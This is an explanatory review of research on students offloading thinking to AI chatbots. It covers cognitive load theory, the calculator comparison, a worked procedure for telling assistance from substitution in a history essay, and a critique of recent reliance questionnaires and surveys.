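# Cognitive offloading to AI among students: what it is, how it is measured, and who is most at risk

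## What cognitive offloading is and why AI worries educators

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires, such as writing a shopping list, following a map or working out a tip on a phone. The standard definition, from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), is "physical action to alter the information processing requirements of a task" in order to reduce mental effort. The paper's examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. By this definition, offloading is neither good nor bad.

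Educators took up the term "cognitive offloading" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because students can now have a chatbot do the thinking an assignment is meant to exercise. That thinking is the assignment's target work, and letting AI do it is substitution.

Most students now use AI for schoolwork. In PISA 2025, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, 86% of students across OECD member countries had used a chatbot for at least one of the schoolwork purposes on the questionnaire, and about one in five used one almost every day (Hong, 2026, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*). In a poll of 1,054 British undergraduates, 94% had used AI for assessed work (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*).

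Totals like these cover very different behaviour. In the British poll, 61% had asked AI to explain a concept, while 12% had put AI-written text straight into assessed work. Even figures on "getting answers" are hard to interpret. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 63% of American teenagers who use AI get answers to their schoolwork from it. This includes students who then improve the answer with what they know, some of whom may be thinking quite hard. In the same survey, 66% of users said AI helps them understand the work and not just finish it faster.

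### Why people offload

People usually offload because their working memory is small. Working memory holds information while a person is using it, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, put its capacity at perhaps as few as four new items at a time. Past that point the learner is overloaded and learning suffers. Writing information down avoids this limit. Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, note that people reliably do better on memory and perception tasks when they may offload than when experimenters forbid it. In some experiments, offloading cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026).

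Lodge and Loble apply this reasoning to the classroom using cognitive load theory, which separates the difficulty of the material (intrinsic load) from the difficulty added by its presentation or by side tasks (extraneous load). A two-step equation has more intrinsic load than a one-step equation, and a muddled worksheet adds extraneous load to either. A student who lets software check her grammar while she works out her argument reduces extraneous load, which leaves more working memory for the argument. If she types "write me an essay", she also offloads the intrinsic load and skips the thinking the exercise was meant to make her do. Whether a task is intrinsic or extraneous depends on the lesson, since in a grammar lesson the grammar is the material.

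### What generative AI adds

Older tools mostly took over storage and calculation. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, use Richard Heersmink's distinction between two ways of dividing work with a tool. The tool can do a minor, routine part of a larger task, as a calculator does the arithmetic in a maths problem, or it can do most or all of the task, as a satellite navigation system finds the whole route for the driver to follow. Generative AI can work in either way. It can proofread an essay, or it can write the essay, leaving the student only to write the prompt and check the result.

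Kelly and Burkell regard the kind of thinking that students can now hand over to AI as new. They use Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of educational aims that rises from recalling facts through analysis to synthesis and evaluation. Basic arithmetic is near the bottom, while comparing two accounts of a war and defending a view about them is near the top. A chatbot will do the latter on request, and will also evaluate the resulting essay if asked.

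A pupil who uses a calculator for a school maths problem must still work out that it calls for division and which number to divide by which, but a pupil with a chatbot can photograph the page and get the answer. Lodge and Loble suggest now thinking of every assignment as group work with a partner that has access to practically all human knowledge. A student can benefit from working with that partner or let it do everything, as students in groups always could.

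### Doing well now and learning for later

The worry about AI depends on a distinction between performance and learning. Performance is what a student can do in the moment with whatever help is available, while learning is a lasting change that shows later, when the help may be gone. Lodge and Loble describe learning as building schemas, which are organised structures of knowledge in long-term memory. An expert can handle harder problems than a novice because she has large schemas to draw on, even though her working memory is no better.

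Most adult tasks are judged by the result, and it doesn't matter whether someone remembered an appointment unaided or used a reminder. School assignments are unusual because the finished work has little value in itself. A teacher has no use for thirty essays on the same short story, and assigns them because students learn by writing them.

Practice seems to bring about that change better when it takes effort. Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learners down in the short run but make the learning last. In the generation effect, for example, students who must produce a word from a cue remember new vocabulary significantly better than students who simply read the word over, even though reading is easier and feels adequate. Difficulty helps only when the effort goes into what the student is trying to learn. A confusing worksheet is difficult but teaches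 nothing extra, and material that is far too hard overloads the learner.

AI can improve students' performance while reducing how much they learn, which Lodge and Loble call the performance paradox. In a 2025 randomised experiment in Turkey, which Lodge cites in Information Age, high school students solved maths problems better with an AI assistant but did badly once they lost access to it.

To notice and correct for this, students need metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, which includes judging how well one has understood something. People also use metacognition to decide whether to offload. They weigh, often without being aware of it, whether a task is worth doing in their heads, and they do not judge this very accurately. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* concludes that people have systematic biases in how they offload, and that these biases stay stable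 over time. For example, people generally use too many reminders, according to *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (2022).

An unnecessary reminder wastes a few seconds, but a student who overestimates her understanding stops studying too soon. AI makes this mistake easier because its explanations are fluent, and following a clear explanation feels much like being able to write it. Lodge and Loble call the result an illusion of competence. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a possible instance among medical students who worked through virtual patient cases in one of four ways: with the cases alone, with lecturers' feedback, with an AI diagnostic tool, or with both the tool and feedback. Students with both did best, while those with only the tool scored lowest and were the most confident. The brief account gives no scores or group sizes, so it is better as an illustration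 than as evidence.

### The educators' case

In *Protecting the Student Mind in the Age of AI*, Medina (2026), who teaches English and special education in New York City, describes asking an 11th-grade class how Kate Chopin uses irony and getting the reply, "I use ChatGPT. How am I supposed to know that?" Medina accepts calculators and calendars as sensible aids, but she argues that a reading or writing assignment "is the practice", so a student who hands it over misses the practice.

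In its strongest form, the concern is that students lose not only practice but also the subject knowledge they need to think critically. Lodge and Loble argue that critical thinking depends mostly on such knowledge, though they allow that some skills, such as recognising that one is stuck, transfer between subjects. A historian who doubts a document does so because she knows what else was happening when it was written. Students build that knowledge through effortful work, which AI can do for them immediately. The result looks as good or better, so the grade doesn't reveal what the student failed to learn, and for the reasons above she may not notice it herself. She needs the same knowledge to tell whether an AI's answer is biased or wrong. The less she has, the more she must take on trust, and the more attractive the tool becomes for the next assignment.

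Offloading is riskier for children than for adults. A child who offloads a skill to AI from the start may never learn it, whereas an adult may only grow rusty. The child would then have nothing to compare the AI's work with.

Each step in this argument is plausible, and decades of psychology research support the steps about memory and effort. But broad correlations cannot show whether the whole chain operates in ordinary schools. In PISA 2025, students who used AI almost daily tended to score lower in science than other students, even after the OECD accounted for socioeconomic status. Hong also quotes the OECD's warning that the pattern may come from which students adopt AI and how they use it. Weaker students, for example, may seek help more often. Students are also worried about AI's effects. In a RAND survey that Education Week (2026) reports, the share of American middle school students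 concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% that December, though Heather Schwartz of RAND points out that thinking so "isn't proof" of harm.

### The sceptics' case

People have worried about offloading since at least Plato, who has Socrates complain that writing will make men forgetful. Hardly anyone now thinks that literacy made humans less intelligent. When calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, teachers feared that students would come to depend on them. Kelly and Burkell cite a mid-1970s *Mathematics Teacher* survey in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders.

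Researchers then tested the fear. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) sum up the two meta-analyses as showing that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They add a newer pooled analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This analysis is less relevant to students because it concerns adults keeping abilities they already had, and healthier people may also be more willing to use technology. Still, educators who are certain that AI must erode thinking have to explain why the last predictions of this kind did so badly. Some of the evidence for those predictions has also weakened. Parts of a well-known 2011 finding, that people remember less when they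 expect to be able to look something up, have repeatedly failed to replicate.

A more philosophical objection is that the line between thinker and tool is drawn in the wrong place. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an outside object can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it, can consult it easily, and believes what he reads in it without checking. On this view, a test that takes away a student's tools measures only part of her thinking, and objecting that she can't do the work without them is a little like objecting that she can't do it without her memory.

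Margondai and colleagues think, with good reason, that the argument fits chatbots badly. Otto can trust his notebook, but a language model can give wrong answers that sound confident, so nobody should believe its output without checking. A well-used chatbot is more like an adviser than a memory. Even if a tool can be part of someone's mind, schools would still have to decide which abilities a student should have when the tool is absent or mistaken.

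### How far the calculator comparison goes

The comparison holds for routine parts of a larger task. Proofreading is the example that Kelly and Burkell give. AI proofreading may well weaken students' spelling, or stop it from improving, but if the time goes into the argument then most teachers would accept the trade, just as they accepted slower mental arithmetic in exchange for harder problems. (Kelly and Burkell note that there is little evidence that calculators even did slow it.)

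It holds less well for the rest. Pupils usually learn arithmetic by hand before a teacher lets them use a calculator, whereas a twelve-year-old can have AI write her essays before she has learned to write one. The calculator studies give some hint that this order matters. Hembree and Dessart's findings were otherwise positive, but in fourth grade sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Ellington found clear gains when students had calculators in tests as well as in lessons. When they took tests without them, the results were mixed, though she found no harm.

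Calculators left problem-solving to pupils, which may be why their problem-solving improved, but students can hand that work to AI too. Kelly and Burkell think GPS navigation is the closer parallel to AI because it takes over an entire complex skill. They cite a systematic review which found that people who rely more on GPS tend to know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. But people who are bad at finding their way also use GPS more, so the relationship runs in both directions. It will be equally hard to separate cause from effect in studies of weak students and heavy AI use.

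The calculator record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of decline, but it doesn't show that AI will be harmless. Margondai and colleagues treat the claim that generative AI breaks the pattern as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems about right for long-run effects on ability. The claim that a particular student skipped the work on a particular assignment is much narrower and doesn't depend on those long-run effects.

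### Why offloading is not the same as cheating

Cheating means breaking a rule about how to do the work, while substitution means letting AI do the thinking in the student's place. The two often occur together, as when a student submits a chatbot's essay as her own, but either can happen without the other.

Students can miss the intended learning even when they use AI in permitted ways. Many universities allow students to brainstorm with AI or have it explain difficult ideas, and students see little wrong with either. In the British survey, 58% considered AI explanations acceptable for assessed work, compared with 15% for pasting in unedited AI text. Kelly and Burkell argue that these permitted uses deserve as much care as using AI to write essays. If a course exists partly to teach students to find a research question, a chatbot that lists ten good questions does the work students were meant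 to practise. The same is true when AI explains a hard passage that students were supposed to work out themselves.

Students can also use AI in a forbidden way without learning any less. Suppose a history teacher bans AI, and a student plans and writes her essay alone, then asks a chatbot to fix the commas. She has broken the rule, and the school may have good reasons to enforce it, such as fairness to other students, but she has still done all the historical thinking the teacher wanted.

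This is why students' reports of honest use are only mildly reassuring. In the Dartmouth (2026) survey of 1,003 American college students, most reported using AI to learn and few said they use it to cut corners, though many thought their peers do. These reports may be accurate, but a student who follows the rules and intends to learn can still ask for one explanation after another without ever trying the problem herself.

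## Deciding which uses of AI count as offloading in a given assignment

Nearly every use of AI offloads something, so uses should be judged by whether AI did the work that the assignment was meant to make students practise. This is rarely clear from the student's request alone. Asking AI to summarise an article skips the whole exercise if the lesson is about reading, but it does little harm if the student is only choosing which of forty articles to read properly. A teacher therefore has to decide what students should do themselves before anyone can measure whether they did it.

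Suppose Nadia, a 16-year-old with a chatbot on her phone, has a history assignment on a coal strike in the 1920s. Her teacher hands out two sources, a mine owner's letter to a newspaper and a miner's diary, and asks for an essay that compares their accounts of how the strike began and judges which is more trustworthy.

### A procedure in four steps

1. Name the learning goal, meaning what students should be able to do afterwards that they couldn't do, or couldn't do well, before.
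2. Split the task into parts.
3. Mark the parts that practise the goal. These are the target work.
4. For each use of AI, ask which part it takes over and who directs it.

The instruction "Write an essay about the strike" specifies the product but not the teacher's goal, which is for Nadia's class to get better at comparing accounts and building a written argument from them. The task includes understanding the vocabulary, reading the sources, identifying what each one claims, comparing the claims, judging which to trust, planning the essay, writing it, checking the reasoning and correcting the grammar.

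Splitting an assignment into parts matters because students often hand over some parts and keep others. In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) followed 23 first-year students who used chatbots for linear algebra homework, and concluded that researchers should look for offloading part by part. In a single conversation, a student might work out her own conjecture, ask the chatbot to check it, and then have it write the solution.

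Nadia's teacher can identify the target work by asking, for each part of the assignment, whether she would mind if a helpful older sister had done it. She would accept the sister explaining the word "lockout" but not comparing the sources. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "answer offloading" to mean handing over work that exercises the skills a task is intended to build. Bloom's taxonomy is a poor guide here, since spelling ranks low on it but may be the whole lesson for a seven-year-old.

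The last step also involves checking who directs the work, because a student who has done no thinking can still make an advanced request. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, give the example of a first-year student who asks a chatbot to design a database. Bloom's taxonomy would put the request at its highest level, "create", whether the student had worked out most of the design or none of it. To test for pure delegation, they remove whatever the student pasted in, such as the assignment brief, and check whether she contributed anything to framing or solving the problem. By this test, Nadia is purely delegating if she pastes in both sources and the essay question and adds only "answer this".

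Direction isn't enough by itself, though, because a student can direct a chatbot closely and still have it do her writing for her. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) gave 97 university students a task much like Nadia's, an essay drawing on two texts with opposing views, and a chatbot they could use if they wished. One group of 12 students directed the chatbot in about a third of their prompts, for example by telling it how to structure the essay, but wrote about a quarter of the essay themselves. Another group of 41 gave it almost no direction but wrote about 60% themselves.

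So if AI takes over a part of the assignment that isn't target work, it hardly matters who directs it. If the part is target work, the teacher has to look at how much of it the student still does. If Nadia makes a comparison and then asks the chatbot to criticise it, she has done the comparing herself. If she tells the chatbot which three points to make and has it write the paragraph, she still chooses the points but doesn't practise writing them up.

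### Eight uses of AI in one essay

The table applies the procedure to eight things Nadia might ask for. The same essay could also be used in a grammar lesson, where the goal is to write correct sentences, or in a lesson for students learning English, where the goal is to practise reading and writing it. "Assistance" means legitimate assistance.

| What Nadia asks the chatbot to do | History lesson | Grammar lesson | English-language lesson |
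|---|---|---|---|
| Define "lockout" | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance, unless the lesson is about guessing words from context |
| Summarise the diary so that she needn't read it | Substitution | Assistance | Substitution |
| List the differences between the sources | Substitution | Assistance | Substitution if it replaces reading them |
| Produce an outline | Substitution | Assistance | Assistance |
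| Draft a paragraph | Substitution | Substitution | Substitution |
| Check whether her evidence supports her conclusion | Assistance | Assistance | Assistance |
| Suggest an objection to her argument | Depends on whether she has looked for one | Assistance | Assistance |
| Correct her grammar | Assistance | Substitution | Substitution |

Drafting is the only use of AI that counts as substitution in all three lessons. Correcting grammar is substitution in the grammar lesson but not in the history lesson, and the reverse is true of producing an outline. A school-wide list of good and bad uses of AI will therefore misjudge many assignments.

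Whether some of these uses count as offloading depends on what Nadia does next. Having the chatbot check her argument is assistance as long as she decides what to do about the criticism. If she replies "fix it" and pastes in the result, the chatbot has done the reasoning. In the grammar lesson, she could ask the chatbot to mark the sentences that contain mistakes without correcting them. She would then still practice correcting errors but no longer practice spotting them, and the teacher may or may not accept that.

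A student in the history lesson may still be learning English. Her target work is the same as everyone else's, so she can look up thirty words where a classmate looks up one, and have the chatbot correct every sentence she writes, without skipping any of the history. She still has to find and weigh the miner's claims if the chatbot translates the whole diary, but not if it summarises the diary in her first language, because the summary already picks out the main claims. If the school also counts the essay towards her English, her two teachers need to agree on which goal applies.

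### Two older ideas about help

Researchers still use a distinction that the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall proposed in 1981 to explain why some students learn from the help they get while others only finish the task. In executive help-seeking, a student wants someone else to solve the problem. In instrumental help-seeking, she wants only as much help as she needs to solve it herself, such as a hint or an explanation.

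*Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (Nelson-Le Gall, 1985) argues against researchers who treated asking for help as a sign of dependence. It points out that a child who works alone on a problem for an hour and gets nowhere may look determined, but would have learned more by asking. Similarly, a student who often consults a chatbot isn't necessarily avoiding work. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) sorted 98 adolescents' requests to a chatbot and found that, on average, about three-quarters were instrumental, meaning they sought help with learning. However, an AI did the sorting, and the classification is provisional.

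The distinction depends on what the student intends, which other people can't see, and chatbots make it harder to infer. Kontorovich and Wallach note that a chatbot, unlike the helpers Nelson-Le Gall had in mind, returns text that a student can submit as it stands. One of their homework tasks gave students a finished proof and asked them to explain each step. Because the explanation was the homework, a student who asked the chatbot to "explain this step" was asking it to do the assignment, even though the request sounds instrumental. All 19 submissions stayed close to what the chatbot had written, and six were direct copies. Teachers who tell students to use AI "only for explanations" should check that the assignment itself doesn't ask for an explanation.

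The other idea comes from the educational psychologist Gavriel Salomon, who wrote in 1993 about thinking that people share with tools and with each other. He distinguished a division of labour, in which each partner does a separate part, from a shared activity, in which both work on the same part. As Poquet and colleagues recount, Salomon expected that a division of labour would let less skilled people attempt things they otherwise couldn't, but that they would develop less in "the crucial cognitions so off-loaded". He thought a shared activity might do more for the person's own competence.

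Nadia divides the labour if she types "compare both texts" and leaves the comparison to the AI. She shares it if she writes that the owner seems to exaggerate the violence because he wanted the police called in, asks whether the letter supports that, and argues with the reply. Dividing the labour is harmful only when the AI does the crucial part. In the extract reprinted in New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, Salomon counts the ability to offload intellectual tasks among the things education should teach.

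In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are changes in performance while a person uses it, from effects *of* it, which are the learning that persists when the person works without it. They argue that both depend on the person engaging mindfully with the technology.

### Dependent and autonomous offloading

*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first terms for this kind of distinction that were made for AI. It separates dependent offloading, in which people delegate the core thinking to AI, from autonomous offloading, in which they use AI as support but still direct the thinking. The study adapts the idea from research on how people help each other, where dependent help is a ready-made solution and autonomous help is the means of finding one.

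The study followed 516 university students and 73 early-career workers, mostly in China. They filled in three questionnaires, two weeks apart. In the first, they reported how they used AI, for example whether they "prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly" (dependent) or use its suggestions "as a starting point for my own thinking" (autonomous). In the second, they reported how interested they were in thinking problems through, whether AI made their tasks quicker and easier, and how far they relied on it to make decisions such as which information mattered. In the third, they rated their own creativity, depth of thinking, independence of judgement and ability to work without AI.

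People who reported more dependent offloading later reported leaving more decisions to AI and having less interest in thinking problems through. Both were associated with lower self-ratings on all four abilities. Autonomous offloading was associated with more interest and higher self-ratings, and had no clear relation to leaving decisions to AI. The associations were modest. Confidence in working without AI correlated at −0.23 with dependent offloading and at 0.20 with autonomous offloading, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

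Both kinds of offloading had the same correlation, 0.22, with finding that AI made tasks quicker and easier. Nadia therefore can't learn much about which kind she has been doing from how smoothly the evening went. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether people can tell in some other way. Checking their own understanding while using AI seemed to help people somewhat. Among those who did so most, the link between dependent offloading and leaving decisions to AI was less than half as strong as among those who did so least. The link between dependent offloading and lower interest was about the same in both groups.

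The two kinds of offloading were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, so a person can do a lot of both. This fits the case for judging assignments part by part, since Nadia might argue carefully with the chatbot about the diary and then have it write her conclusion.

The study can't show that dependent offloading weakens anyone's abilities, because it asked people what they believe about themselves and didn't test them. Zhu and colleagues also measured those beliefs only at the end, so people may have delegated more because they already doubted their abilities. Another problem for teachers is that the questions covered everything people used AI for. Someone who lets it write complete replies to routine emails would score as a dependent offloader without having skipped any target work. The terms are useful for describing how a student works with AI, but the teacher still has to supply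 the learning goal.

### Hard cases

A chatbot's complete answer can sometimes be good study material. Mathematics students have long learned from worked examples, and Kontorovich and Wallach cite research showing that these help novices in particular, provided that learners explain the steps to themselves. But a student who wants a full solution to study and one who wants something to hand in can make the same request. Nadia could ask for a model comparison of two sources about a different strike, work out why it is persuasive, close it, and then write about her own sources. She would still make the comparison she is meant to practise. A model answer to her actual question is riskier because it makes that comparison for her. She may still learn from it, but she would need to show that by doing another comparison without it.

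Disability accommodations are legitimate assistance, even when they take over something that other students must do for themselves. In the history lesson, a student with dyslexia might have software read both sources aloud. This is an easy case, because the lesson isn't meant to teach decoding print and the student still has to work out what the miner is claiming. In a reading lesson, the software does take over part of the class's target work, but if she is entitled to it, her own learning goals have to take that into account. Nelson-Le Gall's account of help-seeking supports this, although she wasn't writing about disability. She held that some problems call for executive help, and that people should judge a request differently when the child could not reach the goal without help. An accommodation covers only what the school granted it for, so being allowed read-aloud software doesn't entitle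 the student to have a chatbot compare the sources. A teacher who classifies uses of AI without first checking who has accommodations will count the school's own arrangements as substitution.

Beginners need more help than advanced students, and it is hard to say how much is too much. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) cites the assistance dilemma, which Koedinger and Aleven named in 2007: too little help leaves a student stuck, and too much replaces the thinking she would learn from. If Nadia has never assessed a source before, asking AI what makes a diary trustworthy may be the only way she can start. Two years later, the answer to the same question might give her what her teacher wants her to recall. Target work can also shrink as students improve. Once a student has planned twenty essays competently, her teacher may let her use AI for the outline and spend the time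 on the argument.

A test based on who directs the work is also harder on beginners, because directing takes knowledge. In Shakiba and Chaffey's study, first-year software engineering students rarely set explicit constraints on the AI's output at any point in the semester. The researchers think novices don't yet know enough to do so, though they didn't test this explanation. A beginner's vague prompt may mean that she wants to avoid the work, or just that she doesn't know what to ask for.

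Finally, the student's goal may differ from the teacher's. Kontorovich and Wallach describe a student who sets out to understand why two non-zero matrices can multiply to give zero, questions the chatbot until she does, and then lets it write the solution. She has met her own goal but offloaded the work the task was meant to practise. Under the procedure, this is still substitution, because the assignment defines the target work and its author wanted students to write proofs. But a teacher who learns what happened should respond differently than she would to a student who simply pasted in the question. The student's goal may even be the better one, in which case the assignment needs changing.

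More often, students don't know which uses of AI their teacher considers acceptable. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (Fan, Li and Zhang, 2026) reviews several studies in which students and teachers disagree. In one on English writing, students were more favourable to ChatGPT than their teachers and used it for about a third of their writing time, mainly for editing and brainstorming. In another, most graduate students in the health professions saw AI in graded papers as a threat to integrity but thought it acceptable for ungraded learning and review. That distinction is reasonable as a view of cheating, but it puts learning at risk because students often get their practice from ungraded work.

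Fan and colleagues suggest that rules work best when they specify which help is acceptable and explain why. Nadia's teacher could do most of this in two sentences on the assignment sheet: "Read, compare, plan and write on your own, because those are the skills you are practising. You may use AI to explain words, correct your grammar, and criticise your argument once you have written it."

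## Asking students: questionnaires on AI reliance

The easiest way to find out whether students let AI do their target work is to ask them. Researchers usually do this with a scale, a set of statements (called items) that students rate, often from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The ratings add up to a score. A single item is a poor measure because a student may misread it or answer carelessly, but these errors tend to cancel out over ten or twenty items.

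In 2026, researchers published at least five scales for measuring reliance on AI, all tested mainly in mainland China or Hong Kong. The scales have similar names, but a student could score high on one and low on another.

### How researchers build and check a scale

Chang (2026), in *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, set out to measure which kinds of mental work Chinese college students hand to AI. Chang drafted 26 items from theory and earlier research, and five experts rated each item's relevance. Chang interviewed no students at this stage, so the items reflect what researchers expect offloading to look like.

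Chang then gave the items to 665 students and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which groups items by how people's answers correlate. For example, students who let AI store their notes might also tend to search old chats before trying to remember something, while neither habit strongly predicts whether they have AI draft their essays. The first two items may then reflect one underlying tendency, or factor. An item's loading, usually between 0 and 1, shows how strongly it is related to a factor. Chang dropped three items with loadings below 0.40 and three that repeated others.

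The remaining 20 items formed three factors. Memory offloading (five items) includes searching the AI's chat history before trying to recall something. Assistive offloading (ten items) includes letting AI "analyze complex logic for me", and thinking offloading (five items) includes letting it "make the final decision". The researcher names the groups that the software finds, and those names can mislead. One "assistive" item describes having AI draft an assignment and making only minor revisions, which would count as substitution in all three of Nadia's lessons.

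Exploratory factor analysis finds some grouping in almost any data, so researchers check the result on new people with a confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which items belong together, then calculate how closely that arrangement reproduces the new answers. Chang did this with 1,123 other students. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect and researchers usually hope for at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where lower is better and they hope for 0.06 or less. Treating all 20 items as a single factor gave a CFI of 0.886 and an RMSEA of 0.071. Three factors under one overall factor fit clearly better, with a CFI of 0.951 and an RMSEA of 0.047.

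Good fit shows only that students' answers form this pattern. The three parts still overlap heavily. Chang's figures imply correlations of about 0.75 to 0.84 between them, so a student who scores high on one will usually score high on the others. Chang accepts that the study doesn't fully establish that the parts are statistically distinct. The total score is therefore safer to use than a profile such as "offloads memory but not thinking".

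Researchers also check reliability, which is the consistency of a scale's results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary about equally, it is

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Chang's alpha was 0.944. That is high, but with 20 items an average correlation of only 0.46 is enough to produce it, and six items with the same average correlation would get 0.84. Chang also had 99 students take the scale again a month later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.937. Students evidently describe themselves in much the same way from one month to the next. They could still be wrong both times, just as bathroom scales can be three kilos out every morning.

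To check validity, researchers compare the scores with another measure that should correlate with them if the scale measures what it is meant to. Chang used three other questionnaires, and scores correlated at 0.62 with dependence on AI, −0.23 with how much students monitor their own learning, and −0.08 with how much they enjoy effortful thinking. The thinking-offloading items had almost no correlation with enjoyment of thinking (0.006), which is awkward because one would expect students who let AI make judgements for them to enjoy thinking less.

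A bigger weakness is that all three criteria are also questionnaires, filled in by the same students. A student who thinks he depends on AI will say so on both forms. The evidence would be more convincing if high scorers delegated more in their chat logs or did worse on tests taken without AI. Chang leaves such comparisons to future research.

### What each scale measures

Chang's scale mostly measures delegation to AI, with items grouped by mental function. At least four of its 20 items measure opinions instead, such as whether "moderate reliance on AI is an inevitable trend".

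Jiang and Chen (2026), in *AI-based cognitive offloading by students in higher education in China*, also measure delegation, but they use Bloom's taxonomy to divide it into lower-order tasks (remembering, understanding and applying) and higher-order tasks (analysing, evaluating and creating). After developing the scale on three samples, they used it with 667 university students. Those who saw more value in AI tended to be more capable of using it and to offload more of both kinds of task. Among students who were good at evaluating AI's output, this link disappeared for lower-order tasks but not for higher-order ones, so being able to judge the output may not stop students from offloading higher-order thinking.

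Neither scale measures whether the delegated work was target work. The questionnaire from Zhu and colleagues doesn't either, but it comes closer to what a teacher wants to know by separating dependent from autonomous offloading.

The 22-item AI Dependence Scale measures more than cognitive offloading. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) based it partly on research into smartphone addiction, as they describe in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*. Only one of its four parts, cognitive dependence, is mainly about having AI do one's thinking. The others cover emotional dependence (such as feeling uneasy without AI), functional dependence (such as feeling unable to manage complex tasks without it) and loss of control (such as failed attempts to cut down).

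Wu and colleagues tested the scale on two samples of 400 students at one university, and the fit in the second was excellent (CFI = 0.994, RMSEA = 0.018). The four parts correlated at only 0.21 to 0.26, far less than Chang's three, so two students with the same total can have different problems. One might panic when the chatbot is down, while the other calmly lets it write everything. Dependence also differs from time spent, as scores correlated at 0.48 with the variety of ways students used AI but at only 0.12 with how long they used it.

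The Metacognitive Laziness Scale measures how much students use AI to avoid mental effort. Researchers in Hong Kong and Australia adapted its six items from an older questionnaire on avoiding schoolwork. For example, they changed a statement about choosing easy options to one about choosing AI "so I don't have to think too hard". According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, the team tested the scale on 144 undergraduates in health-related courses. The items formed a single factor, and high scorers were more disaffected with their learning. The researchers don't know whether AI use weakens students' metacognition or whether students who already avoid effort choose to use AI this way. Because the scale measures motive, a student who delegates a lot to AI for lack of time might score low.

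*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes a free website for people who want to examine their own AI habits. Users mainly report how often they do things such as checking an AI's facts against an independent source. They also do two short tasks: finding the flaw in a research claim and listing unusual uses for a common object in 90 seconds. The site gives a score from 0 to 100 in each of four areas, with no overall total.

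Alam calls PAUSE a reflection aid and presents no evidence of its reliability or validity. It isn't designed for under-18s, and Alam says nobody should use its results for admissions, assessment or any other consequential decision. Alam also concedes that several items don't distinguish consulting AI early from letting it take over. A student who opens a chatbot at the start of a task and argues with it for an hour would look like a heavy offloader.

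| Scale | Mainly measures | Another way to get a high score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cognitive Offloading Scale | Delegation, by mental function | Believing that relying on AI is sensible |
| Jiang and Chen's scale | Delegation, by level of thinking | Offloading tasks that aren't target work |
| AI Dependence Scale | Dependence, including feelings and self-control | Being anxious about schoolwork in general |
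| Metacognitive Laziness Scale | Effort avoidance | Admitting to a motive that other students hide |
| PAUSE | Frequency of particular habits | Consulting AI early but still doing the thinking |

### A survey linking AI use to weaker critical thinking

Survey results depend heavily on the questions asked. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited largely through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. In the sample, about 28% were students and nearly half had a doctorate. People who used AI tools more reported more cognitive offloading and scored lower on critical thinking.

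Gerlich then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the relationship between AI use and critical thinking could be explained by offloading. The total relationship was −0.42, made up of −0.25 through offloading and −0.17 separate from it, so offloading seemed to account for about 60% of the total.

However, the offloading questions covered habits such as how often people used search engines like Google and whether they used their phones to remember tasks, rather than their use of AI. The question on how often people used AI tools gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so someone might have counted film suggestions as AI use.

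The critical thinking scores are also based on self-ratings. Gerlich drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, in which people work through problems, but the published questionnaire contains only questions about how people see themselves, such as how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Half of the eight questions concern information from AI. The study therefore shows that frequent AI users said they checked and questioned information less. An overconfident person would score higher on these questions than an equally capable but modest one.

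The paper's figures have problems too. In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table on "deep thinking activities" that had duplicated the table on critical thinking, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. In the new table, the figures for the effect of education still match those in the critical thinking table, although the two outcomes are supposed to be different. The corrected paper also gives two values for the correlation between AI use and critical thinking (−0.49 and −0.68) and two for offloading and critical thinking (−0.48 and −0.75). All four correlations are negative, but their strength is unclear.

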